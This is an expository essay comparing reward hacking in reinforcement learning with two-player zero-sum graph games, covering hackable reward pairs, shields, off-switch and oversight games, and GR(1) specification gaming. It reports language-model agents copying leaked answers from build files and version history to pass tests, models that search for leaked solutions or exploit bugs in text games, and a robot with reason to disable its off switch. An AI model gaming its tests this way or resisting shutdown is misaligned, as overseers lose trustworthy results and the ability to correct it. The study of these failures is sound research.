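# Do two-player zero-sum graph games fit reward hacking by a learning agent?

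## Reward hacking and graph games: the two ideas to be compared

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer picks a reward that ought to track the outcome they want. Reward hacking is a failure in which the agent finds behaviour that raises the reward but makes the outcome worse.

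Graph games come from logic and theoretical computer science. Two players move a token forever along the arrows of a finite diagram, and the token's route determines who wins or how much one player pays the other. In the standard version, one player's gain equals the other's loss.

The theory of two-player zero-sum graph games has strong theorems about what each side can guarantee. These would apply to reward hacking if it could be treated as such a game, with the agent playing against the designer and the loophole as a winning move. But a trained agent may not meet the theorems' assumptions.

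### A case from training

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents on a mixture of tasks, reports a clear example of reward hacking. In CodeWorld, one of the programming environments used for training, a model had to supply an implementation in a target directory. It copied a finished one from a folder of build files elsewhere in the same environment. On other tasks, models looked up the official fix in the project's version history.

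Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the reward in such environments is a passing test suite, and copied code passes the tests as well as original code does. The developers wanted a model that can write the code, and copying doesn't teach it to do that. They therefore deleted the revealing history, the build files and the spare copies, and protected the test files from changes.

Removing copies of the answer may not stop models from searching for them. Gui tested frontier models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut earlier, in training environments that did leak answers. This explanation is an inference, but the searching itself is documented in the records of the runs.

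The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. In CodeWorld, the proxy reward is passing the tests, and the true reward is something closer to "working code that the model produced itself".

### Policies, returns and hackable pairs

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

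Running a policy π produces a sequence of states and actions, with a reward at each step. The discounted return of the run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The expected return J(π) is the average of this sum over all the runs π might produce.

There is a second way to write J(π), and most of the theory of reward hacking depends on it. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ instead of 1. This table of discounted visit counts is the policy's occupancy measure. Now take the sum that defines the return and sort its terms by state and action, not by time. Every visit to the pair (s, a) contributes the same reward R(s, a), multiplied by that visit's discount, and the discounts for that pair add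 up, on average, to F(s, a). Hence

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The policy affects this formula only through F, and the reward only through R. For a given policy, a proxy and a true reward therefore assign values to the same table of visits.

A simplified version of the CodeWorld case, with invented numbers, has a single state, "new task", in which the agent can either write the code or copy it. Written code passes the tests six times in ten, and copied code always passes. The proxy reward is 0.6 for writing and 1 for copying. The true reward is 0.6 for writing and 0 for copying. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to the state add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

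| Policy | F(write) | F(copy) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Copy half the time | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Always copy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each row down the table has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the row above.

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this pattern into what they describe as the first formal definition. Fix an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

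J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. A tie does not count as opposite order, so the rewards can be unhackable even if the proxy gives two policies the same value and the true reward does not.

Under this definition, a pair of reward functions can be hackable even if no training run would ever move from π to π′. Skalse and colleagues deliberately did not require such a move, because nobody can predict well which policies an optimiser will pass through. Hackability is thus a property of two reward functions, and it makes reward hacking possible. Reward hacking is the event in which an agent moves to a policy with more proxy reward and less true reward.

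Their example of a cleaning robot shows how delicate the property is. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. Suppose the proxy pays only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2), so this pair of reward functions is hackable. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward.

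Small changes in what the owner wants can matter just as much. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every room. If the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone under the proxy (2 against 1) but lower under the true reward (2.5 against 3).

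Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the set of policies. The examples so far assumed a robot that either cleans a room or does not. If the robot can randomise, the proxy that ignored the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, returns 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen returns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. This result depends on the linear formula for J, as do Skalse and colleagues' theorems on how rarely a proxy is unhackable.

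### The game on a graph

A Markov decision process is close to a two-player graph game, but it lacks a second player who makes choices. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) counts chance as half a player, which makes a decision process a game for one and a half players.

The basic two-player model drops chance and adds an opponent. The game is played on an arena, a finite directed graph in which every vertex has at least one outgoing edge and belongs to one of the two players. A token starts on some vertex. The player who owns the token's current vertex picks an outgoing edge and moves the token along it. This repeats forever, and the resulting infinite path is called a play. Both players see the whole graph and every move.

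An objective specifies which plays each player wins. In a reachability game, one player wins if the token visits a target vertex at least once. A safety game is a reachability game seen from the opponent's side, so the player wins if the token never visits a forbidden vertex. In a parity game, every edge carries a whole number, called its priority, and one player wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. That player wins a play that settles into 3, 6, 3, 6, … and loses one that settles into 3, 3, 3, …, whatever came before. A parity objective can express a simple demand such as "the server becomes free again and again".

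In a mean-payoff game the edges carry weights, and the outcome is the long-run average weight per move. One player, Max, wants the average high; the other, Min, wants it low. Max's payoff is the average and Min's is its negative, so the two always sum to zero, which is where the term zero-sum comes from. (The discounted sum from reinforcement learning is also a standard objective for graph games, so the form of the payoff is not what separates the two subjects.)

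A strategy specifies the next edge for every finite path that ends on one of the player's own vertices. Bertrand and colleagues note that strategies are sometimes called policies, and the two terms mean the same thing. In a positional strategy, the choice depends only on the current vertex.

The central notion is the value, which describes what each player can guarantee. Each of Max's strategies has a worst case, which is the payoff when Min makes the reply that is worst for Max. Max's value is the best of these worst cases. Min's value is the lowest upper limit that Min can enforce on the payoff. Max's value never exceeds Min's. When the two are equal, that number is the value of the game, and either player can work it out before the first move.

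They do not coincide in every game. In rock-paper-scissors each choice loses to some other choice, so without randomising neither player can guarantee anything. Mean-payoff games behave much better. They are positionally determined, a result that Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, trace to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski among others. Every vertex u has a number val(u) such that

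val(u) = max over Max's strategies of (min over Min's strategies of the outcome from u) = min over Min's strategies of (max over Max's strategies of the outcome from u),

and each player has one positional strategy that secures this value from every starting vertex. It does so against any opponent, including one that remembers the entire play. Randomising does not help either side.

### A three-vertex game by hand

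One example game has three vertices, A, B and C. Max owns A and can keep the token there (weight 1) or send it to B (weight 4). Min owns B and can send the token back to A (weight 0) or on to C (weight 2). The only edge from C goes to A and has weight −6.

Because positional strategies are enough, each player has only two plans to consider. Once both have chosen, the token eventually repeats a cycle, and the outcome is the average weight on that cycle. If Max stays at A, the average is 1. If Max goes to B and Min returns the token directly, the cycle has weights 4 and 0, which average 2. If Min takes the detour instead, the weights are 4, 2 and −6, which average 0.

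| | Min returns to A | Min detours through C |
|---|---|---|
| Max stays at A | 1 | 1 |
| Max goes to B | 2 | 0 |

Max can guarantee 1 from A by staying there but only 0 by going to B, so Max's value from A is 1. Min's value is also 1, because Max can get at most 1 if Min plans the detour but can get 2 if Min plans to return the token directly. From B and C, the token reaches A within two moves, and Max can then stay there. Those first moves don't affect the long-run average, so all three vertices have value 1.

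A neater check does not need the list of strategies. Give every vertex u a gain g(u), its supposed value, and a bias b(u), which records how favourable a start it is apart from the long-run average. Dorfman and Zwick state the condition these numbers must meet. When all the gains equal the same number g, the condition is that b(u) must be the best available total of (edge weight − g + bias of the next vertex), where "best" means largest at Max's vertices and smallest at Min's. Here g = 1 works, with biases 0 for A, −6 for B and −7 for C. At A, staying gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and leaving gives 4 − 1 − 6 = −3, so Max stays. At B, returning gives 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the detour gives 2 − 1 − 7 = −6, so Min takes the detour. At C, the single edge gives −6 − 1 + 0 = −7. Finding such numbers in a large arena is much harder than checking them, although *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*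 (2026) gives a method that takes only somewhat more than polynomial time.

Min's best move at B looks like a mistake, since it gives Max 2 when another move would give Max 0. A short-sighted Min would choose the move that gives 0, and Max's best response would be to keep going to B, for an average of 2. The value of 1 is the average Max can guarantee, so it is a poor forecast of what Max will get against a weak opponent.

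Who owns B matters just as much, even with the same graph and weights. If Max also owns B, a single player makes every choice and the best average is 2. If a biased coin decides at B and returns the token directly three times in four, a round trip from A earns an average of 3 over an average of 2.25 moves, or about 1.33 per move, so Max should go to B after all.

### What the model was built for

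These games first appeared in the study of automata and logic and later became important for program verification and synthesis, according to the print edition of the textbook *Games on Graphs* (2026). Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and synthesis means constructing a controller that meets a given specification.

In a game that models a level crossing, the controller decides when the barrier moves, and the environment decides when trains come. The specification might be that no train ever passes while the barrier is up, which is a safety objective, and that the road opens again and again, which a parity objective can express. A winning strategy for the controller is a program that meets the specification whatever the trains do. In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (academic year 2024–2025), Brice describes the two-player zero-sum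 game as a useful abstraction for enforcing a property despite an unpredictable environment. For several systems with different objectives, Brice uses games with more players.

Engineers treat a railway controller's environment as an enemy because a controller that works against an enemy also works when the environment has no aims. The assumption can provide this guarantee even though trains don't try to hit cars. Graph games could likewise be applied to reward hacking as a description of what agents do, or only as a way to prepare for the worst, and the second use is easier to defend.

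Either way, five assumptions need testing. Some are explicit in the textbook model, and we make the others when we use the game's value to predict or plan.

1. There are two players. Somebody other than the agent must own part of the arena and make choices there. In CodeWorld a stray folder lay in the agent's path, and a folder chooses nothing.
2. Their payoffs are opposed. Every gain in proxy reward would have to be an equal loss of true reward, yet in the coding example an agent that learned to write better code would raise both.
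3. Both sides play as well as possible. A guarantee does not need this, but a forecast does, and training produces a policy that may be far from the best available.
4. Both sides know the arena, and it is small enough to solve. The *Maco-RL* developers found the leaks by watching models use them.
5. The payoffs stand before play begins and do not change. Designers revise a reward when they notice that it has gone wrong, and many proxies are learned rewards, the output of a model trained on human or AI judgements, whose scores in unfamiliar situations nobody has checked.

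## Who the two players would be

A graph game needs two players who make choices. In reward hacking, the trained agent is the obvious candidate for one of them. For the other, researchers have tried the environment, the designer, an imaginary player who chooses the true reward, and a safety filter called a shield. Each choice of second player gives the game a different payoff, and under one of these choices a hack can't appear in the game.

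A small arena with invented numbers is enough to compare them. The designer owns the first vertex and can either run the agent or shut it down, which gives a true reward of 0 per step from then on. Running the agent moves the token to a vertex that the agent owns, where it picks one of three loops and stays in it forever. The payoff is the long-run average reward per step, so rewards from the opening moves don't affect it.

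| Loop | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 |
| Tamper | 3 | 0.2 |
| Destroy | 0 | −10 |

Switching from "work" to "tamper" is a reward hack because the proxy reward rises from 1 to 3 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.2. Switching to "destroy" is far worse for the designer, but it isn't a hack because it also lowers the proxy reward.

### The agent against its environment

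In the standard reading of a graph game, one player is the system under design and the other is its environment, as in the level crossing example. In Brice's example of a hydroelectric dam, rain can cause a flood once the water is high, so a winning strategy for the dam's controller is to release water before it gets that high.

In a reinforcement learning version of this, described in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed on their bodies. At each step the robot received the task's reward and the adversary received the negative of that reward. The two took turns learning, each against a frozen copy of the other. The aim was to train robots that could cope with friction or weight different from the simulator's. On four tasks, these robots earned more reward on average than conventionally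 trained ones, even when no adversary was pushing them.

In both cases the payoff is the objective the designer wrote down, which is the proxy. The true reward is not part of the game, so a hack counts as a win. In the small arena the environment has no choices to make, and the agent gets its best payoff, 3, by tampering. The solution gives no indication that this is a problem. An adversary could even make the hacking worse. If a robot were rewarded for some useless movement, the adversary would try to prevent the movement, and the robot would probably learn to perform it more reliably.

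An experimenter has to record hacks separately from the payoff to see them in such games. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this with 21 text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). They gave language models a mock file system containing planted shortcuts, left each game's reward function unchanged, and added a detector that flagged every use of a shortcut. In one-player games the model could read a hidden solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games it could read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

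Averaged over twelve models, the hack rates were 12.7% of runs for the hidden solution, 34.8% for the bug, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions and 3.8% for inserting text. So the models hacked both with and without an opponent. Roth and colleagues also varied how they described the opponent, from very weak to cutting-edge, but for most models this changed the hack rate by less than one standard error. That makes some sense, because a hack violates the intentions of the designer, who isn't a player in either kind of game.

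### The designer against the agent

The designer can be a player by owning some vertices, such as those where the designer can inspect or stop the agent. The agent owns the vertices where it acts. In the zero-sum version, the designer's payoff is the true reward and the agent's payoff is the negative of that reward.

In the small arena, a strict opponent would choose to destroy, which gives an average of −10. Shutting down guarantees 0, so the value of the game is 0 and the designer should shut down.

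A trained agent may behave differently from the opponent. If it maximises the proxy, it tampers and the designer gets 0.2, which is 0.2 more than the designer would get by shutting it down. If training has only found "work", the designer gets 1. If the proxy reward for "destroy" is raised from 0 to 4, the proxy maximiser destroys, as the opponent would, and the designer should shut it down. The agent's behaviour changes because the proxy now gives the highest reward for the worst outcome, not because the agent has become more hostile.

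Shutting down is a sound guarantee for the designer in all these cases, because it gives up at most 1 per step and avoids a possible loss of 10. But the advice to shut down assumes the proxy maximiser will choose "destroy", and that forecast is wrong whenever the maximiser prefers something else.

The zero-sum version also leaves out the proxy, so it can represent a loss of true reward but can't distinguish a hack from sabotage. To represent a hack, the game must use the proxy as the agent's payoff, and then the two players' payoffs no longer sum to zero.

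Most work that treats the designer or a human overseer as a player has dropped the zero-sum assumption. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes training from human feedback as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The designer leads by choosing the reward and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and the optimiser responds with the policy that scores best. Reward hacking is then an ordinary best response to a badly chosen reward.

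Committing first doesn't change the leader's value in a zero-sum game, but it can change it a lot in other games. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader earns 2 if both players move at once and 3.5 by committing to an even mixture of two actions. The leader gets 3.5 only if the follower, when indifferent, chooses the action that is better for the leader. The same issue arises in the small arena if "tamper" and "destroy" both have a proxy reward of 3. A proxy maximiser is then indifferent between them, and the designer gets 0.2 or −10 depending on which it chooses. A cautious designer would assume the worse outcome, even though the agent has no reason to prefer it.

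Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work out what a leader should do when the follower is a language model. In their example, the model initially answers a political question with a slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The model maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. With their settings, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e raised to its reward.

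If the reward equals the user's own values, the neutral answer rises only to 0.23 and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the leader exaggerates by setting rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral answer rises to 0.69 and the user gets 1.69 on average. Moving towards the neutral answer raises both the user's value and the model's reward, so the leader's and follower's interests partly coincide.

Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards must lie between 0 and some bound B, the best reward function gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with. The rewards of 0 and 3 in the illustration are therefore the best possible for B = 3, with a threshold of 1.69. Rewards are bounded because large ones drive the model far from its starting behaviour, where hacking becomes more likely. But the leader is supposed to have a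 good model of what the user wants. The theory limits how far the policy can move towards a hack but does not specify which behaviours would be hacks.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) has a model search for exploits while an opposing auditor learns to recognise them. Each has its own objective.

Models in which a human can stop an agent go further and make the players partners. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. Both players receive the human's payoff, which is 0 if the robot is switched off and U, an amount the robot doesn't know, if it acts.

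Suppose the value U of the robot's plan to the human is equally likely to be 4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 2, because a human who knows U will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The result depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants. A robot that takes its reward function as given has reason to disable the switch unless the human never errs. An agent trained on a proxy looks more like this robot.

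In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the idea to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. They prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, an agent that gains by acting alone more often can't make the human worse off by doing so. The designer has to create those conditions by building suitable penalties into the payoffs.

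### When the designer has no move left

In many training runs the designer has no off-switch vertex. The designer fixes the reward and the environment, starts the optimiser, and looks at the result afterwards. The value of a game is a maximum over the agent's strategies of a minimum over the opponent's. If the opponent owns no vertex with a choice, it has only one strategy, which is to do nothing, and the minimum drops out. What remains is

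max over policies π of J_proxy(π),

where J_proxy is the expected return under the proxy. This is a one-player game, or a Markov decision process if there are chance moves.

A person in the environment counts as a second player only if their choices respond to the payoffs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with their own game. If the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of its surroundings, the human's vertex becomes a chance vertex, where permission comes with a fixed probability p whatever U is. In the numerical example, waiting is then worth p times 1, which is never more than the value of acting at once. The human still presses the switch sometimes, but the presses carry no information about U.

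The "adversary" in a one-player game is thus the optimiser. It searches for the policy with the highest proxy return, and where the proxy overpays for some behaviour, the search tends to end up there. It doesn't need to be against anybody. For the running agent in the small arena, three levels of true reward are worth separating:

- the best available, which is 1;
- the worst available, which is −10;
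- the true reward of the policy with the highest proxy return, which is 0.2.

In a zero-sum game over the true reward, the agent either maximizes or minimizes that reward, depending on which player controls it. An agent that hacks its reward maximizes a proxy instead, and the true reward it earns can lie anywhere between the maximum and the minimum.

The designer can still be a player who moves once, at the start, by choosing the reward. That gives the Stackelberg game again, but the agent is still the only player after that move. Deleting the leaked answers in CodeWorld was also a designer's move. It changed the arena itself, and the agent again made all the choices in the new one.

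### The agent against a chooser of the true reward

Another possible opponent chooses the true reward function instead of moving in the arena. The agent owns every vertex except the chance vertices, and it settles on a policy first. The opponent then chooses from the reward functions that the evidence hasn't ruled out. The payoff is the policy's return under the chosen function, which the agent tries to maximize and the opponent tries to minimize.

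Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies this way. Their opponent may pick any reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured on the behaviour of a known reference policy. The harm the opponent can do depends on how strong that correlation is and how far the new policy differs from the reference.

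Hacks can appear in this game, and Liu and colleagues adopt a definition that suits it, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the small arena, tampering is a hack by this definition if the reference policy works and earns 1, but not if it sits idle and earns 0. Because the definition uses a known policy for comparison, it is useful to a designer who already has an acceptable policy to fall back on.

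Suppose the designer has often watched the agent work but has never seen it tamper, and knows only that the true reward for tampering lies between −5 and 3. Setting "destroy" aside, the opponent will choose −5 against a policy that tampers. Working guarantees 1, so the agent should work. The actual reward for tampering is 0.2, which is far above the opponent's −5, but working is still better.

This opponent represents the designer's ignorance rather than a real person. The agent is on the designer's side, since the designer trains it to do well against the worst case. The order of play also differs from that of an ordinary graph game, because the opponent makes a single choice in response to the agent's complete policy. If the opponent had to announce the reward function first, the agent could simply optimise that function and would not need to be cautious.

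### A shield against the learned agent

A shield is a program that blocks a learning agent's actions when they could lead to breaking a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. In game terms, the learner owns the vertices where it proposes an action, the shield owns those where it passes the action on or replaces it, and the environment owns those where the next observation arrives. The shield wins if the play never reaches an unsafe vertex. It controls neither the learner nor the environment, so its strategy has to work whatever they do.

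Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy. A computer builds the shield before training starts, from two descriptions that the designer supplies.

1. The designer writes the safety rule as an automaton, a finite diagram that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on. For the tank, this includes how long the valve has held its setting.
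2. The designer writes a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes everything the environment might do. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.
3. The program combines the two into a safety game. Each vertex pairs a state of the rule with a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks an observation and the controller then picks an action. For the tank this game has 602 states.
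4. The program finds the winning region, the set of vertices from which the controller can stay safe forever. It starts with all the safe vertices and deletes any at which some observation would leave the controller with no action that stays inside the set. Each deletion can expose others, so it repeats the step until nothing changes.
5. The shield permits an action only if the action leads to a vertex in the winning region.

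The finished shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. A tank at 93 litres would reach 99 at most, but one at 94 could reach 100. The shield accounts for these three seconds because of the repeated deletions in step 4. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also counts a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that avoids trouble whatever the environment does.

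In the game that the program solves, the controller is the shield and the learner together. They are separate once the shield is in use. The shield either gives the learner a list of permitted actions or checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if necessary. In both arrangements the guarantee covers every choice the learner could make, whether the learner is a half-trained network, a proxy maximiser or a strict opponent. The shield can therefore be designed without a theory of what the agent is trying to do. However, the guarantee depends on a correct abstraction, and it no longer holds if the real tank does something that the abstraction rules out.

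A shield removes some actions but doesn't repair the reward. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, a learner choosing from a list of permitted actions faces a Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. This is again a one-player game, and the learner can still hack the proxy reward in it.

In the small arena, a shield with the rule "never destroy" leaves the agent only "work" and "tamper". The proxy maximiser still tampers. But a strict opponent can no longer push the payoff below 0.2, so the value of the game rises from 0 to 0.2 and the designer can safely run the agent. Raising the proxy reward for "destroy" to 4 no longer makes a difference. A rule that also prohibited tampering would raise the guarantee to 1, but the designer would have to know about tampering to write it.

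Newer shields can allow a little risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that calculates, for each action, the probability of an eventual breach if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as 5% over the next 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. A user who wants a worst-case guarantee can replace the chance moves with choices by an adversary.

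Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has been used little in reinforcement learning, although its theory is well developed. Their software removes much of the programming work, but users still have to supply a model of the environment. They may have to write it in a specialised language that many practitioners don't know, and for very large systems the calculation becomes an obstacle.

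## Winning strategies that nobody wanted: specification gaming inside graph games

A shield is one product of synthesis, in which a program solves a graph game and turns the winning strategy into a controller. The controller is certain to meet its specification, but it may do so in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. This is very close to reward hacking, and it happens in games whose players are strictly opposed. The exploit comes from the winning player, which represents the system being designed, not from the opponent, which represents the environment.

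### Assumptions that a controller can break

Few controllers can meet their guarantees in every possible environment. For example, a robot can't deliver parcels through a door that stays shut forever. The designer therefore writes down an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G for the system, and asks for a strategy that makes "A ⇒ G" true in every play. This implication is false only when A is true and G is false, so the system wins any play in which A fails, even if the system itself made A fail.

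*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Many synthesis tools accept specifications in a class called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its assumptions and guarantees combine safety conditions with conditions of the form "the play visits this set of vertices infinitely often". Leaving the safety conditions aside, the system wins a GR(1) game if

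the play visits some assumption set only finitely often, **or** it visits every guarantee set infinitely often.

The class is popular because a program can solve these games in time quadratic in the size of the graph. For full linear temporal logic (LTL), a richer language for describing infinite runs, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

First drafts of a specification are often unrealisable, meaning that no controller can meet them. The usual remedy is to add assumptions about the environment, which Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) automate in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their program finds a strategy with which the environment defeats every controller, then proposes assumptions that rule it out. Each new assumption makes the specification easier to meet, but it may also give the controller one more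 condition to break.

### A delivery robot and a door

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels from a depot to an office, and the environment controls the door between them. In each round the environment moves first and either opens the door or leaves it shut.

- If the door is open, the robot can deliver a parcel and return, or it can wait.
- If the door is shut, the robot can wait in the depot or roll onto the doormat.
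- The door can't open while the robot is on the mat. In each later round the robot can stay there or back off.
- After a round in which the door is open, it stays shut for at least one round.

The assumption is that the door opens again and again, and the guarantee is that the robot delivers again and again.

A patient robot wins by waiting whenever the door is shut and delivering whenever it is open. A blocking robot also delivers while the door is open, but the first time it finds the door shut, it rolls onto the mat and stays there. The door then never opens again, which makes the assumption false, so the blocking robot wins too. The winning condition does not distinguish between the two strategies, so the solver may return either.

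To compare this with reward hacking, let the proxy reward be 1 if the play satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, and let the true reward be the discounted number of deliveries. Suppose the door starts shut and opens every tenth round if the mat is free.

| Robot | Does the door keep opening? | Deliveries | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | One every ten rounds, forever | 1 |
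| Patient for a year, then parks in the depot | Yes | One every ten rounds for a year | 0 |
| Blocking | No | None | 1 |

Replacing the robot that parks after a year with the blocking robot is a reward hack in the strict sense, because the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the deliveries stop. The specification and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it. Replacing the patient robot with the blocking one isn't a reward hack in this sense, because the proxy reward stays at 1.

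Real synthesis tools produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of three columns and two rows. The robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners. The obstacle represented another robot, which was assumed to keep visiting the other two corners and so always clear the passage eventually. Slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, returned a strategy in which the robot parks forever in the passage or in one of the obstacle's target corners. The obstacle can then no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the robot wins without having to keep visiting its own corners.

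GR(1) tools prevent some exploits by using a stricter reading of the implication from assumptions to guarantees. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a system must grant every request in the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that the environment never repeats a request before it gets a grant. If the system grants nothing, the environment cannot satisfy both parts of the assumption, so the system wins under the ordinary reading. Under the stricter reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, so it loses at the first missing grant. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, no single step violates it, and the system can again win by withholding grants.

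### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to allow only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the system does, as *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) requires. A program can test for this by swapping the players' roles and checking whether the environment has a strategy that makes A true. The assumption that the door opens again and again fails this test, because the door has to shut after each opening and the robot can then roll onto the mat and block it for good. The designer could weaken the assumption to "again and again, either the door opens or the robot is on the mat". The blocking robot then loses, because the assumption holds and the robot misses its guarantee. The patient robot still wins. However, the designer has to think of the mat to write this assumption. Bloem and colleagues also consider the restriction to assumptions the environment can always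 keep rather strong as a general requirement.

Another repair changes the payoff. The ordinary specification treats three of the four possible outcomes as equally good. Bloem and colleagues rank the outcomes more cooperatively, using numbers whose order is all that matters.

| Does the assumption hold? | Does the guarantee hold? | Ordinary payoff | Cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
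| No | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 1 | 0 |

The blocking robot produces the outcome in the last row, so its payoff drops from the highest to the lowest. This change in payoff is the graph-game version of correcting a proxy reward.

The ordinary payoff also causes trouble when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. In another example, an air traffic system has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more do, the system has already won and may stop serving planes altogether. Bloem and colleagues want controllers that are correct, keep working when assumptions fail, keep trying when they can't be sure of success, and help the environment satisfy its assumptions. None of the eleven approaches they compared met all four goals.

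Majumdar and colleagues keep the payoff unchanged and restrict the strategies. They require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite play, the environment must still have some way to satisfy its assumptions. The blocking robot violates this requirement as soon as it parks on the mat permanently. The patient robot meets it even if the door stays shut forever, because the door could have opened at any time.

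A single play isn't enough to check this requirement, because it depends on what else could have happened. The designer therefore can't add it to the specification as another objective and has to change the algorithm instead. The standard algorithm accepts a position if the system can force progress towards its next goal, or if it can keep the play away from the states that the assumption requires. The new algorithm accepts the second case only if some move, by either player, still leads towards a goal.

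In theory the new algorithm adds little computation, since the number of steps on sets of states still grows with the square of the graph's size, but it was about ten times slower on the mazes. For a maze of three columns and twenty rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a strategy with 64 states, and the new one took 201 seconds to find a strategy with 5,799. The standard algorithm's strategy blocked the obstacle in every maze where blocking was possible. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states for the same maze and the new one needed 6,000. So much of the original difference in size arose because blocking the obstacle is simpler than sharing the maze with it.

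A non-conflicting controller can still obstruct its environment. For example, a robot could sit on the mat, back off for one round in every hundred, and deliver if the door opens in that round. This strategy counts as non-conflicting because the door could still open infinitely often, but a real door that opens on its own schedule might almost never open in the right round. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which comes from assuming a "maximally flexible" environment. Their example is an obstacle that has to go back and recharge its battery before it can use the route the robot has left open.

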